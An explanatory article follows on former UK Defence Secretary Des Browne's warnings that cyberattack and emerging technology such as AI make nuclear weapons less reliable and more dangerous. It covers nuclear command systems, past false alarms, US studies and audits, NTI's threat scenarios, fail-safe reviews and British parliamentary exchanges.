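# Des Browne on cyberattack, emerging technology and the risk of nuclear war

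## Des Browne's roles and how nuclear forces are controlled

Des Browne, Lord Browne of Ladyton, is a Scottish Labour politician who was Britain's Defence Secretary from May 2006 to October 2008 and has since worked mainly on nuclear disarmament and the risk of nuclear war. In 2015 he warned that cyberattack might leave Britain without a reliable nuclear deterrent. A cyberattack here means a deliberate act to alter, disrupt, deceive, degrade or destroy computer systems or the information in them. Browne has argued since then that cyberattacks and newer technologies such as artificial intelligence make nuclear weapons less dependable and more dangerous, and that governments with nuclear weapons should check their own systems for ways those systems could fail. In 2026, in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, he called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning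 AI far more capable than humans in every domain.

### Career and affiliations

Browne was born in 1952, practised law in Scotland and entered the House of Commons in 1997 as the member for Kilmarnock and Loudoun. Before moving to the Defence Ministry, he held junior posts in Northern Ireland, employment and immigration and spent a year as Chief Secretary to the Treasury. In June 2007 he also became Secretary of State for Scotland. That year he persuaded Parliament to vote to replace Trident, Britain's system of submarines carrying nuclear-armed ballistic missiles, though he later came to have doubts about the system.

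Browne was convenor of the Top Level Group, a cross-party body of parliamentarians, from October 2009 to March 2014. Many of its members were former foreign and defence secretaries or heads of the armed forces. The group favoured multilateral disarmament, in which nuclear states agree to cuts together, rather than Britain giving up its weapons alone. Browne left the Commons in 2010 and joined the House of Lords that July. The Lord Speaker announced Browne's retirement on 23 February 2026, effective that day, according to *Retirement of a Member* (2026) in Hansard, Parliament's official record.

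Outside Parliament, Browne has worked mainly through the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the European Leadership Network (ELN). Former senator Sam Nunn and philanthropist Ted Turner founded NTI, an American non-profit, in 2001 to prevent attacks with weapons of mass destruction and disruption, including cyber weapons. NTI lists Browne as vice chair from 2014 to 2026. He also co-founded the ELN. According to its *About* page, the ELN is a charity founded in 2011 that links more than 450 past, present and future European leaders and works on the gravest risks to the continent's security.

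Browne has chaired the European Leadership Network (ELN) from the start and appears to still chair it. The ELN's *Des Browne* page lists him as chair, but it is partly out of date, since it also lists him as convener of the Top Level Group, a post he left in 2014. The Charity Commission's official register entry, *Trustees European Leadership Network*, is better evidence because it lists him as chair and is recent enough to include two trustees who joined on 10 February 2026.

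He is also a co-convener of the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group (EASLG), an informal group of about fifty former senior officials and experts who draft practical proposals for reducing nuclear and other military risks in the region. The Nuclear Threat Initiative lists his fellow co-conveners as the German diplomat Wolfgang Ischinger and the Americans Nunn, Ernest Moniz and Christine Wormuth. An older description, the European Leadership Network's *Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group*, also listed the former Russian foreign minister Igor Ivanov, and described the group as having participants from the United States, Canada, Russia and fifteen European countries. Ivanov is no longer listed as a co-convener, which is a loss for a group that set out to build trust between Russia and the West through dialogue.

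His newest affiliation is with ControlAI. *Lord Des Browne*, his contributor profile at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, describes him as an adviser to the group. ControlAI's *About Us* page describes it as a non-profit that campaigns, drafts legislation and lobbies politicians to reduce the risks of AI to humanity.

Because Browne has held so many posts, it is easy to credit him with words that other people wrote. For example, Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer (2018) wrote NTI's report on cyberattack, *Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age*. Browne convened the study group behind it with Moniz and Nunn, and the three signed the foreword, but according to a notice at the front, the report's views are not necessarily those of NTI's board. The EASLG's statements are joint documents, which Browne signs along with dozens of others. His speeches in the Lords and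 the articles under his name alone are the most reliable guide to his own views.

### From warning to launch

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, means the people, procedures and equipment through which leaders receive warning, decide, and send orders to nuclear forces. In the United States, satellites with infrared sensors detect the hot plumes of ballistic missiles soon after launch, and ground radars detect the missiles themselves some minutes later. Officers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) judge whether the signals amount to an attack. If they think so, a call goes to the White House, where the president hears the assessment and the options. Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. Once the president has chosen an option and proved their identity with a code, military commanders turn the decision into a short coded message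 to the crews of the missiles, submarines or bombers. The crews check the message against codes they already hold, and at least two people must act together to launch.

All this has to happen within the flight time of a missile, which is roughly half an hour from Russia to the United States and less from a submarine near the coast. Detection, assessment and the transmission of orders use up much of that time. Decision time is the time left for the leader between a warning of attack and the last moment to respond.

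How much those minutes matter depends on where a country keeps its weapons. American land-based missiles sit in fixed silos whose positions an enemy knows, so a president who waits for the first explosions may lose many of them. The alternative is launch on warning, which means firing nuclear missiles after an attack is detected but before it lands. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer put the number of nuclear weapons poised to launch within minutes at nearly 1,000 in 2018. They argue that the vulnerability of the silos would put a president under extreme pressure to act on a warning that might be false. The pressure is real, but a president who waited would still have the missiles on submarines at sea, which an attack on the silos would not destroy.

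All of Britain's nuclear weapons are carried on submarines. The Royal Navy has kept at least one nuclear-armed boat on patrol at all times since 1969, and an enemy would have to find that boat to destroy it in a first strike. A prime minister who receives a warning can therefore wait to learn whether it is true without losing its missiles. British governments have said since 1998 that these missiles are at several days' notice to fire. An order to fire must go from the prime minister through a naval headquarters outside London, and then to the submarine by very low frequency radio, which can reach a boat under water. Each prime minister also leaves a sealed letter of instructions aboard every submarine in case an attack destroys the government before it can send an order.

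A forged warning is therefore a less pressing danger for Britain than for the United States. The harder questions for Britain are whether its submarine stays hidden and whether its missiles work when the order arrives. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer write that new digital technology can improve submarines' performance but can also create weaknesses in forces that planners have traditionally counted as survivable.

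A submarine on patrol is protected by an air gap, which means its computer systems are separated from the public internet and other outside networks. This blocks the easiest way in for a hacker, but it does not protect against software or components that someone tampered with before the boat sailed.

Any such system has to meet two competing demands. Positive control is the assurance that nuclear weapons will work when properly ordered, and negative control is the assurance that nobody will use them by accident, by mistake or without authority. A lock that opens only with a code from higher command strengthens negative control because a rogue crew cannot fire without the code. But it weakens positive control, because a loyal crew cannot fire either if an attack cuts communications before the code arrives. Britain has not put such a lock on its submarine missiles, so a crew can still carry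 out the prime minister's letter after the government has been destroyed. To prevent misuse, Britain relies on the crew's discipline and the number of people who must cooperate in a launch.

Cyberattack threatens both kinds of control, and defending one can weaken the other. Extra checks on an order make it harder to pass off a forgery, but they also give an intruder more places to block a genuine order.

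### The failures of 1980, 1983 and 2010

Warning and communications systems have failed badly even without enemy interference. In 1980, NORAD's screens showed missiles heading for the United States. Officers determined that the alarm was false with only minutes left before the president would have had to order retaliation. They traced it to a faulty computer chip. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflecting off clouds for five incoming missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with so few missiles and reported a malfunction.

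In the third case, a hardware fault in 2010 cut contact between the US Air Force and 50 nuclear-armed missiles in Wyoming. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer say in one passage that the outage lasted 45 minutes and in another that it lasted "nearly an hour". The fault weakened positive control but did not eliminate it, because the United States keeps aircraft that can send launch commands to the silos if the control centres on the ground fail.

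Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer acknowledge that none of these incidents was a cyberattack, and that no cyberattack on a nuclear weapons system had been publicly disclosed when they wrote in 2018. They use the incidents as a guide to what an attacker might cause deliberately, for example by tampering with infrared sensors before the military receives them or by feeding false alerts into the computers that relay warnings.

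The incidents show that a false signal can travel most of the way to a leader, and that one hardware fault can cut off a whole squadron of missiles. They are weaker evidence that an outsider could do the same. In 1980 NORAD's officers could check their screens against the satellites and radars that were supposed to be feeding them, which had detected nothing. An intruder, unlike a broken chip, would want the different sources to agree. That would make the deception far more dangerous but also far harder, because the intruder would have to corrupt several separate systems at once. Past incidents are not enough to determine whether the added danger outweighs the added difficulty.

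### The Defense Science Board study

The most important official study behind Browne's argument is the Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013). The board is a committee of outside experts that advises the US Secretary of Defense. The Pentagon asked it to review how well military systems would withstand cyberattack and to devise ways of measuring progress. A 24-member task force spent 18 months on the study and heard more than 50 briefings.

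The task force sorted attackers into six tiers. Those in the lowest two exploit publicly known weaknesses, and those in the middle two have the money and skill to discover new ones. Attackers in tiers five and six can spend billions of dollars and several years creating weaknesses in otherwise well-protected systems. The board placed only a few countries in these tiers, including the United States, China and Russia. The United States "cannot be confident" that its critical information technology will work against an opponent of that class that combines cyber tools with the rest of its military and intelligence power.

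Part of the evidence came from exercises. Small "red teams", military hackers who play the enemy, used tools anyone could download from the internet and disrupted their own side so thoroughly that organisers typically had to restart the exercise without the intrusion. There were also real intrusions, such as an infected flash drive that compromised the Pentagon's classified networks in 2008. From the late 1970s Soviet intelligence had collected every keystroke from 16 electric typewriters in American diplomatic buildings in Moscow and Leningrad, and the Americans found out only because a friendly intelligence service tipped them off. The typewriters had no internet connection, so the case is a good reason not to trust air gaps too much.

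The board's findings on nuclear weapons were narrower than the headline suggests. It found a gap in testing but did not report a flaw that would stop a missile from launching. The board noted that the military regularly tests the nuclear force for reliability and readiness, but that nobody had assessed most of its systems from end to end against an attack from the top two tiers. A 2007 Air Force study had looked at part of the problem for land-based missiles but stopped short of a full assessment. The board expected deterrence to remain viable for the foreseeable future, but it based this on attackers' motives rather than on evidence that the systems were secure. It reasoned that the few states capable of such an attack had much to lose and that the United States could work out who was responsible for an attack on that scale.

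The board therefore asked for "immediate action to assess and assure national leadership" that the nuclear deterrent would survive a top-tier cyberattack. Planners had long used "survivable" for forces that could absorb a massive nuclear strike and still retaliate, and the board wanted the word to cover cyberattack too. It proposed that the Secretary of Defense make US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, responsible for keeping the weapons and their NC3 available under such an attack, including one through suppliers or insiders.

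The board regarded nuclear weapons as the ultimate response, even to a catastrophic cyberattack, and did not argue for relying on them less. It recommended isolating a small part of the conventional force from other networks, for example twenty bombers out of a fleet of hundreds, so that a president would have a non-nuclear option to use first. It also said it lacked confidence in the critical computer systems of America's allies, and in 2015 Browne asked the British government for the same end-to-end assurance about Trident.

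## The argument that cyberattack weakens nuclear deterrence

Browne made his request in November 2015, the week David Cameron's government put the cost of replacing Britain's four Trident submarines at £31 billion. He said ministers were obliged to assure Parliament that they had assessed the system from end to end, found its weak spots and protected them against the most capable attackers. Without that, he saw "no guarantee" that Britain would have a reliable deterrent or that the prime minister could use it "when he needs to reach for it", according to the BBC's *Trident 'could be rendered obsolete by hackers'*.

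The Chancellor, George Osborne, had just promised more than £3.2 billion for cybersecurity over five years. Browne thought this "nowhere near" enough if it had to cover nuclear command systems, according to Silicon UK's *Trident ‘Could Be Rendered Useless By Cyber Threat’*. Osborne also intended the money for public networks and online services, so it was reasonable to ask how much would reach Trident. Browne's other reason, based on Moore's law, was weaker. He took the observation that chip power doubles about every two years to mean that attackers' capacity had doubled and doubled again since the Defense Science Board's 2013 study. But defenders can buy faster chips too, and the board had ranked attackers by money and skill, not computing power.

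Malcolm Rifkind, a Conservative former defence secretary, told the BBC that nuclear weapons do not need a 100% guarantee of working, and that what matters is whether an enemy thinking of attacking "would be prepared to take the risk" that they will. This is a strong reply. Each Trident submarine on patrol carried forty warheads, according to *Hacking UK Trident* (Abaimov and Ingram, 2017), a study for the British American Security Information Council (BASIC), a London think tank. An enemy who was 90% sure that hackers had disabled the submarine would still face a 10% chance of losing its largest cities, and very few war aims are worth that risk.

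Rifkind's argument works less well if the enemy is the hacker. A state that had secretly planted malicious code in Trident would know about it when the prime minister did not, and might put its risk far below one in ten. But it could not test the code against a real launch order, and it would have to trust that no engineer had since removed it. Such sabotage might tempt a reckless government but would probably not reassure a cautious one. Rifkind also said nothing about the situation Browne described, in which a prime minister tries to use the weapons.

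In *MOD Cyber Defence*, BASIC, like Browne, saw the danger as malicious code preventing a launch rather than as an unauthorised launch. But it overstated the American evidence. It said the Defense Science Board thought foreign powers had likely already compromised strategic nuclear systems, when the board had found that nobody had tested most of those systems against a top-tier attack. Ken Livingstone, who was helping to run Labour's defence review, treated the warning as another reason to give up Trident, whereas Browne had asked only for an assessment and protection.

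### Whether an air gap is enough

Franklin Miller, a former White House defence official, said Browne was "grasping at straws". In remarks to the *Guardian* that Tech Monitor reprinted, Miller said the American nuclear command system stands alone and does not use the internet, so the board's warning did not apply to it. But the board's study named the nuclear deterrent when it asked for immediate action.

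Two security specialists made a similar argument about Britain in Infosecurity Magazine's *Former UK Defense Secretary in Trident Cyber Warning*. Jens Monrad of FireEye thought isolation made a cyberattack less likely than direct sabotage. Sean Sullivan of F-Secure expected the submarines to be safe from intrusion. He thought someone might one day damage confidence in Trident by causing mysterious maintenance problems, but that this was a long way off. Ewen Lawson, a research fellow at RUSI, told Tech Monitor that Browne's logic was generally "sound" but the warning was "a little bit of a scare story". He also said it was too big a leap to conclude from the air gap that Trident was safe.

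The fullest answer came from Andrew Futter, who studies nuclear weapons at the University of Leicester. In *Is Trident safe from cyber attack?*, written for the European Leadership Network, which Browne chairs, Futter (2016) argued that anything with so many computers and so much software must be vulnerable in some way. In passages that The Herald quoted, he wrote that the worst case was sabotage of the submarine or its weapons. An attacker would almost certainly have to begin while companies were building them or while a boat was in port for maintenance and software updates, when an air gap at sea offers no protection.

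Futter also wrote that there was evidence of hackers trying to compromise the radio system that carries launch orders to American submarines. This is the most concrete claim in the British debate, but evidence of an attempt does not show that the hackers succeeded.

The usual example of an attack across an air gap is Stuxnet, malicious software that destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Abaimov and Ingram write that subcontractors unknowingly carried it in. Stuxnet shows that an air gap can fail, but it is weaker evidence that such attacks are easy. Futter (2016) points out in *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* that it took years of expert work, did limited damage and killed nobody. Futter concluded in that paper, on which Browne gave comments, that cyberattack did not yet fundamentally undermine the role of nuclear weapons. He thought a comprehensive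 assessment for Trident was "clearly a must", but saw no need to scrap the programme.

The Ministry of Defence refused to discuss details, but said in March 2016 that it continually assessed the security of the whole deterrent programme, including against cyber threats. If so, it was already doing much of what Browne had asked for, though outsiders had only its word for this. Kentish (2017), in *UK's nuclear submarines vulnerable to 'catastrophic' cyber attack sparking nuclear conflict*, reported that the ministry also claimed nobody could hack the submarines at sea because they were not connected to the internet. Abaimov and Ingram called that claim "patently false and complacent". They thought good protection could reduce the danger but never remove it, and that the danger came mainly from states, because only the best-resourced private groups could mount such attacks.

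Browne's position softened for a time. In the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Ask an Expert* (2017), a January interview about American forces, he described nuclear weapons as among the most highly secured systems there are. He said nobody could give 100% assurance about any computer-based system, and suggested that governments consider keeping some older technology and a "person in the loop". This is more defensible than his 2015 position, because no government could meet a demand for a guarantee, but governments can look for weak spots and reduce them.

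Browne was sharper again in June, just after the WannaCry attack had used a stolen cyber weapon to hit about 300,000 computers, including some in the National Health Service. He said it was "irresponsibly complacent" to imagine that the digital systems at the heart of nuclear weapons were immune, according to ADS Advance's *BASIC consideration of Trident subs' vulnerability to cyber-attacks* (2017). He was commenting on a study by Abaimov and Ingram, who estimated that better cybersecurity for Trident would cost several billion pounds over 15 years. If that is roughly right, he had good reason to doubt that Osborne's £3.2 billion would cover it.

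### NTI's four scenarios

The study group that Browne chaired with Moniz and Nunn looked first at the United States. Its members included a former head of US Strategic Command and the political scientists Joseph Nye and Scott Sagan. At the first of its two meetings, in September 2016, members agreed that the threat deserved concern and began to identify the systems and attacks that mattered most. At the second, in June 2017, they analysed four scenarios. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer built their 2018 report around these scenarios, though members did not have to agree with everything in it. The report describes the scenarios as plausible and as representative of the gravest threats but gives no probabilities, so a government can use them to see what could go wrong but not to decide which danger to spend money on first.

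The first is a false warning. During a crisis with Russia, NORAD's screens show incoming missiles in the middle of the night. The president knows that hackers may have faked the signals but has only minutes, too little time to find out, to decide whether to launch or risk losing a large part of the American force. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer think the most likely culprit would be a third party or a non-state group. A hostile state would be more likely to blind the warning system to hide a real attack.

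They do not resolve the question of who would have both the means and the motive for such an attack. On the Defense Science Board's ranking, only a few states have the resources for the most elaborate attacks, and those states have the least to gain from a panicked American launch. A terrorist group might want such a launch but would probably lack the means to cause it. The scenario requires an unusual attacker, but it is still possible, because a smaller state or a very capable criminal group might have enough of both.

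In the second scenario, an attack cuts communications. Russian commanders receive an unlikely warning of American missiles and know that hackers have been trying to get into their systems for months, but they cannot reach their American counterparts to ask about it. An attacker might also cut leaders off from their own commanders, or crews from their weapons. The supporting cases are mostly civilian. In 2003 a computer worm shut down safety displays at the Davis-Besse nuclear power station in Ohio for five hours, and a 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid also blocked the power company's customer phone lines. These are weak analogies, since a nuclear force has backup channels that a customer phone line lacks.

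The better argument concerns satellites that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. An enemy might attack them early in a conventional war to blind ordinary troops, and the victim might mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear strike. This could happen without anyone faking a warning or wanting a nuclear war.

The third scenario is closest to Browne's worry about Trident. Someone inserts malicious code into a component before it reaches a weapon or its delivery system, and the code lies dormant until a crisis. A credible false claim to have done this could be nearly as damaging. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer think the most dangerous moment might be the discovery of the code, when leaders would not know how far it had spread or what the enemy meant to do next. In the most extreme case, which they consider the least likely, a president might feel forced to use the weapons before they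 stopped working. As evidence, they cite industry speakers at a 2016 Air Force workshop, who confirmed that outsiders can compromise the defence supply chain. They also cite a warning about relying on foreign suppliers from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after American warheads.

The last scenario is theft. During political unrest in a European country that hosts American nuclear bombs, the security systems at a base go down, and weeks later at least one weapon turns out to be missing. The precedent is Incirlik air base in Turkey, which lost power during the attempted coup of 2016 and whose Turkish commander was detained. A mutiny caused the trouble there, and hacking could at most have helped thieves, who would still have had to get a bomb out of a vault. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer consider a forged launch order less credible than any of the four scenarios,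 though they think the risk may grow.

### Doubt about the weapons and mistaken use

Browne and NTI make two claims that need different evidence. One is that doubt about whether nuclear weapons will work weakens deterrence. The other is that false or missing information makes leaders more likely to use the weapons by mistake.

The first claim matters most to Britain, which relies on a single type of submarine. The likely attacker is another state, and Futter said in an interview for NTI's *Cyber Threats to Nuclear Weapons* that states were much more likely to try to disable an opponent's nuclear systems than to cause a launch. Rifkind's reply weakens the first claim considerably, because an enemy would have to be very sure its sabotage had worked before it could ignore the weapons.

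His reply does not address the second claim. Weapons that are certain to work are just as dangerous if a leader fires them on a false warning, and more dangerous if they can be launched within minutes. Futter thought terrorists would find it easier to deepen a crisis or provoke mistaken use than to take control of a weapon. Beyza Unal of the think tank Chatham House told the New Statesman that she worried most about a leader making a faulty decision based on bad information. She cited a false public alert of a missile attack that went out when someone pressed the wrong button and stood for 38 minutes.

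The second claim is stronger because it does not require anyone to break into a weapon, and ordinary faults caused the false alarms of 1980 and 1983. It is strongest for the United States and Russia, which keep missiles on prompt alert, and weaker for Britain, whose prime minister can wait before responding.

Even so, the foreword that Browne signed puts much of its emphasis on the first claim. It asks whether the deterrence strategy of the Cold War has "become dangerously obsolete". Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer repeat the question in their conclusion but do not answer it, and one of their guiding principles is that the United States will need a reliable deterrent for as long as nuclear weapons remain central to its strategy. The foreword also treats the vulnerability of nuclear weapons as a "fact" based on the Defense Science Board's study, although the study did not establish this.

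### More decision time and limits on cyberattack

Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer mainly recommend that the military reduce the danger of mistaken use by developing options that give leaders more time to decide, while keeping the ability to retaliate. They argue that no plausible improvement in cybersecurity would let leaders ignore the chance that a warning is false, so more time may be the only way to compensate. The options could include changing how many missiles stand ready to launch. They do not choose among the options, and the group disagreed about the one they describe in detail.

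Under the "decide under attack" approach, a president who received a warning would order retaliation at once, but the order would take effect only after a set time, such as ten hours, and perhaps only if others had confirmed the attack and identified the attacker. Supporters said the president could cancel the order if the warning proved false, while an enemy would know that a real attack would bring a response. Opponents feared that a president would give a delayed order too readily, that cancelling it might fail, and that news of it might leak and provoke another country to strike first. Some also objected that weapons would fire on the orders of a president who might by then be dead, with no one free to choose a smaller response.

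The opponents seem to have the stronger argument. A president can already gain time by giving no order until the facts are clear, as long as enough submarines survive to retaliate. The delayed order adds near certainty that retaliation will follow, but only by taking the last decision away from a living person. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer left the option for further study.

They also want states to agree not to use cyberattack against each other's nuclear systems. They admit that such norms would be "difficult to verify". Elsewhere, discussing satellites and networks that serve both nuclear and conventional forces, they call a pledge of this kind "essentially impossible" to verify. Spying adds to the difficulty, because a state that finds an intruder in its network may not be able to tell a spy from a saboteur. Futter considers the theft of nuclear secrets the biggest cyber risk by far.

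Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer see a benefit even in a norm that nobody can verify. If states had promised to leave nuclear systems alone, the victim of an attack could more readily assume that it didn't come from a rival state, and would be less likely to retaliate against one. That might calm a crisis, but a state that broke its promise could use the same assumption to avoid blame. As an alternative, they propose that each country separate its nuclear systems from its conventional ones and warn that any attack on the nuclear systems will have serious consequences. Keeping the two apart would take constant work, but a country could start without a treaty.

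The remaining, less contentious proposals include keeping some non-digital equipment, as Browne had suggested, and using varied components so that a single flaw cannot disable everything. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer also want the government to keep experts on call to repair a compromised system and to review the security of American bombs in Europe. They favor talks with Russia and China, partly because a country that secured only its own systems might alarm rivals that could not do the same.

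### What tests and audits have found

The Trump administration's Nuclear Posture Review of February 2018 acknowledged the cyber threat but called NC3 "assured and effective". Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer replied that this could be true only when the assessment was made, and that the Defense Science Board's view was more realistic. Their first point is fair, but it applies even more to the Board's study, which was by then five years old. Much had changed since 2013. The US Navy and Air Force were each spending about $500 million on improvements to strategic command and control, and a law of December 2017 required the heads of Strategic Command and Cyber Command to assess the cyber resilience of the nuclear command system every year. The same law required the Secretary of Defense to plan a wider programme to improve the cybersecurity of nuclear deterrent and long-range strike systems, among others.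 These measures come close to what Browne wanted for Trident, although the yearly assessment covered only command and control.

In *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), the US Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reviewed tests that the Pentagon ran between 2012 and 2017 on weapons still in development. Testers had found flaws serious enough to threaten a mission in "nearly all" of them, according to the audit as quoted in The Intercept's *An Entire Generation of American Weapons Is Wide Open to Hackers* (2018). Using fairly simple tools, the testers took control of systems and largely escaped notice, partly because of poor passwords and unencrypted communications. The officials in charge believed their systems were secure and dismissed some of the results as unrealistic.

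GAO withheld the names of the weapons, so outsiders cannot tell whether any were nuclear, and engineers may have fixed the flaws before the weapons entered service. The audit is better evidence that officials can be confident in systems that the Pentagon's testers found easy to break into. Futter told NTI he had been surprised by the "overwhelming confidence" of officials in several countries that nobody could hack their nuclear systems. The US military services were also slow to add cybersecurity requirements to contracts. In a 2021 follow-up, GAO found that only the Air Force, out of four services, had service-wide guidance on how to do so.

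Later audits dealt with nuclear weapons directly. In 2022 GAO found that the NNSA and its contractors had not fully adopted six basic practices for managing cyber risk, and that their checks on subcontractors were inconsistent. This makes the supply-chain scenario more believable. But GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2023) reports that, according to officials, current American weapons generally contain little information technology at risk because they are old. Newer designs, due to enter the stockpile after 2030, may contain more, and the NNSA had not yet finished counting the systems it would need to protect. Browne's advice to keep some older technology therefore seems sound. The finding is also a reason to worry more about future warheads than today's, though it is little evidence about submarines, missiles or warning systems.

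Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer wrote in September 2018 that no cyberattack on a nuclear weapons system had come to light. In December 2020 the US Department of Energy, the NNSA's parent department, said that hackers had reached its business networks but had not affected its national security functions.

The US military regularly tests NC3, including simulated launches of its land-based missiles twice a year, but it classifies the performance data that would show how reliable the systems are. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* concludes that the overall probability of positive control is unknown. In June 2025 the Pentagon's inspector general completed the *Evaluation of DoD's Ability to Maintain Command and Control of Nuclear Forces*, which deals with the aftermath of a nuclear attack, but did not release even a redacted version.

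## The call for fail-safe reviews and the British government's reply

GAO's audits and the military's own tests each examine only part of the American nuclear force. In a fail-safe review, a state examines its weapons, NC3 and warning systems together, looking for ways that someone could use a nuclear weapon by mistake or without authority. According to the European Leadership Network, Sam Nunn first proposed in March 2020 that nuclear-armed states hold such reviews. Browne later put the idea to the British government.

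The term "fail-safe" comes from engineering, where it describes a system that does no harm when part of it breaks. Berghofer (2025), in *Guarding the unthinkable*, a policy brief for the ELN, gives an early nuclear example from 1958. The US Air Force wanted its bombers to take off when a warning came, but it did not want a false alarm to start a war. The crews would take off and then turn back unless they received a specific order to continue to their targets. The attack would stop if the radio broke, but also if an enemy jammed it, so the safeguard strengthened negative control and somewhat weakened positive control.

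A review can recommend changes to policy and procedure as well as new equipment. The policy changes in *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* (Andreasen, 2024) include a promise never to use nuclear weapons first, and the procedural changes include limits on the president's power to order a launch alone. Designers could also make a bomb that a thief cannot set off. Andreasen, a former White House arms control official, wants future presidents to hold regular reviews so that safeguards keep pace with new threats.

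### The American reviews of 1992 and 2024

The first American review ran from 1990 to 1992. Dick Cheney, then Secretary of Defense, set up a committee under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. He asked it whether the command system could prevent unauthorised use and still carry out a genuine order in time. The committee heard from experts outside government, used red teams and took account of dissent, according to NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026).

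Andreasen credits the committee with more than 50 steps to prevent mistaken or unauthorised use. Most of its findings remain secret, but the outcome of one proposal is fairly clear. The committee considered coded locks for nuclear weapons at sea, and the US Navy finished adding them to its ballistic missile submarines in 1996 or 1997, more than thirty years after it began sending such submarines on patrol. This is the best evidence that outsiders can bring about a change that a service has not made itself. The end of the Cold War probably helped. The committee thought the threat of a massive surprise attack had virtually disappeared, and a navy that expects no such attack can accept slightly less readiness.

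An independent British review would have to consider such a lock too, but it might well reject one so that a crew could still retaliate after losing contact with the government.

The committee also studied devices that would destroy a missile in flight after a mistaken launch. NTI found little public information about what became of that idea. The idea is probably less attractive now than it was in 1992, since a hacker who learned how to trigger the devices could stop a genuine retaliation.

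In December 2021, after lobbying by NTI, Congress passed a law requiring the Secretary of Defense to arrange a new independent review, modelled on the first, of how safe, secure and reliable US nuclear weapons and their supporting systems were. The Biden administration confirmed in October 2022 that the Pentagon would commission it, according to NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review*. Berghofer writes that Congress also mandated the earlier review, but Andreasen says George H. W. Bush's administration started it at Nunn's urging.

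The reviewers finished in 2024 and Congress has been briefed, according to NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World*. Berghofer assumed in October 2025 that Congress had not yet heard the results, but NTI is more likely to know because it worked with Congress on the law. The European Leadership Network's campaign page, *Nuclear Fail-Safe Review*, gave summer 2024 as the expected publication date, but no findings appear to be public.

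### More warheads and less openness in Britain

In March 2021, while NTI was lobbying Congress, the British government's Integrated Review of defence and foreign policy raised the ceiling on the country's nuclear stockpile from 225 warheads to 260. Ministers had previously planned to cut the ceiling to 180. The government also stopped publishing details of its warhead and missile numbers.

Browne called the decision a complete surprise. In NTI's *Q&A*, an interview after the announcement, he said that Britain had spent decades building a reputation as the nuclear state most willing to disarm, and had now lost that goodwill. He saw no good explanation for the new secrecy. He thought ministers were confusing governments' traditional ambiguity about when they would use nuclear weapons with ambiguity about how many weapons they had. He also rejected the argument that the higher ceiling was a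 hedge against an uncertain future, because Britain already had spare warheads it could load onto its missiles.

Browne's other complaint was that Britain had "explicitly" extended the use of nuclear weapons to deterring cyber threats. This overstates the change. Britain promises not to use nuclear weapons against states that have none and that keep to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In 2021 the government only reserved the right to reconsider that promise if emerging technologies "that could have a comparable impact" to weapons of mass destruction made this necessary. But this did open the possibility Browne described, and the government kept the same position when it updated the review in 2023.

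Browne accepted that cyberattacks and other hostile acts short of war had become more serious. He thought governments should respond to them with conventional means, because giving nuclear weapons a role would create more opportunities for miscalculation. He disagreed on this with the Defense Science Board, whose study he had used in 2015. The Board regarded nuclear weapons as the ultimate response to a catastrophic cyberattack.

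Browne's view is more convincing for most attacks. Berghofer (2023), in *Resisting the risks of nuclear mission creep*, points out that victims often cannot tell who carried out a cyberattack, whereas the user of a nuclear weapon could hardly stay hidden. She also notes that the government never defined a "comparable" impact. Its National Risk Register classes any event with more than 1,000 deaths as catastrophic. Of the risks she links to emerging technology, only failure of the national electricity grid reached that level, and a nuclear explosion over a city would kill far more people. Berghofer accepts that future technology might do worse. Even then, a nuclear threat would be of little use against an attacker nobody could identify.

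### The Lords exchange of March 2023

On 6 March 2023 Browne asked the government for its view of the American plan for an independent review, and whether Britain would carry out a similar one. Baroness Goldie, the Conservative defence minister in the Lords, would not comment on American plans. She expressed "absolute confidence" in the safety, security and reliability of the British deterrent but declined to describe in detail how the government assured itself of this, according to Hansard's *Nuclear Weapons* (2023).

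Browne replied that another minister, Leo Docherty, had just promised the UN Conference on Disarmament both transparency and practical steps to reduce nuclear risk, but had not mentioned the American review. Browne said that all nuclear-armed states faced the same risks, so at least Britain and France should commission reviews too. He asked whether the prime minister would raise this with President Macron that Friday.

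Goldie did not answer the question about Macron. She cited a surveillance programme that checks whether warheads remain safe and reliable, the rules on nuclear activity, and a research facility that Britain and France were building together in France. These safeguards mostly concern whether a warhead is safe to store and will work, rather than the risk that a leader fires one because of a false warning. Goldie later added that "very robust procedures" would stop an unauthorised or hostile intervention, which was closer to Browne's point, but she gave no details. She also said that the United States had last held a fail-safe review in about 1991 and did not hold them regularly.

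Lord Trefgarne, a Conservative, suggested that the subject was too sensitive for open debate. That would be a good reason not to publish a list of weaknesses, but Browne had asked only whether Britain would look for them. Goldie said she was happy to discuss the general framework. Lord Walney, a crossbencher, wanted ministers to concentrate on keeping a submarine at sea while the existing boats aged and their replacements were delayed.

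In his question, Lord Reid, Browne's predecessor as Defence Secretary, said that people had several times averted a possible nuclear catastrophe by overriding machines, as Petrov did in 1983. He feared that growing reliance on AI and automated systems was reducing their ability to do so. Goldie promised that "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", Britain would maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times, and she urged other nuclear states to promise the same.

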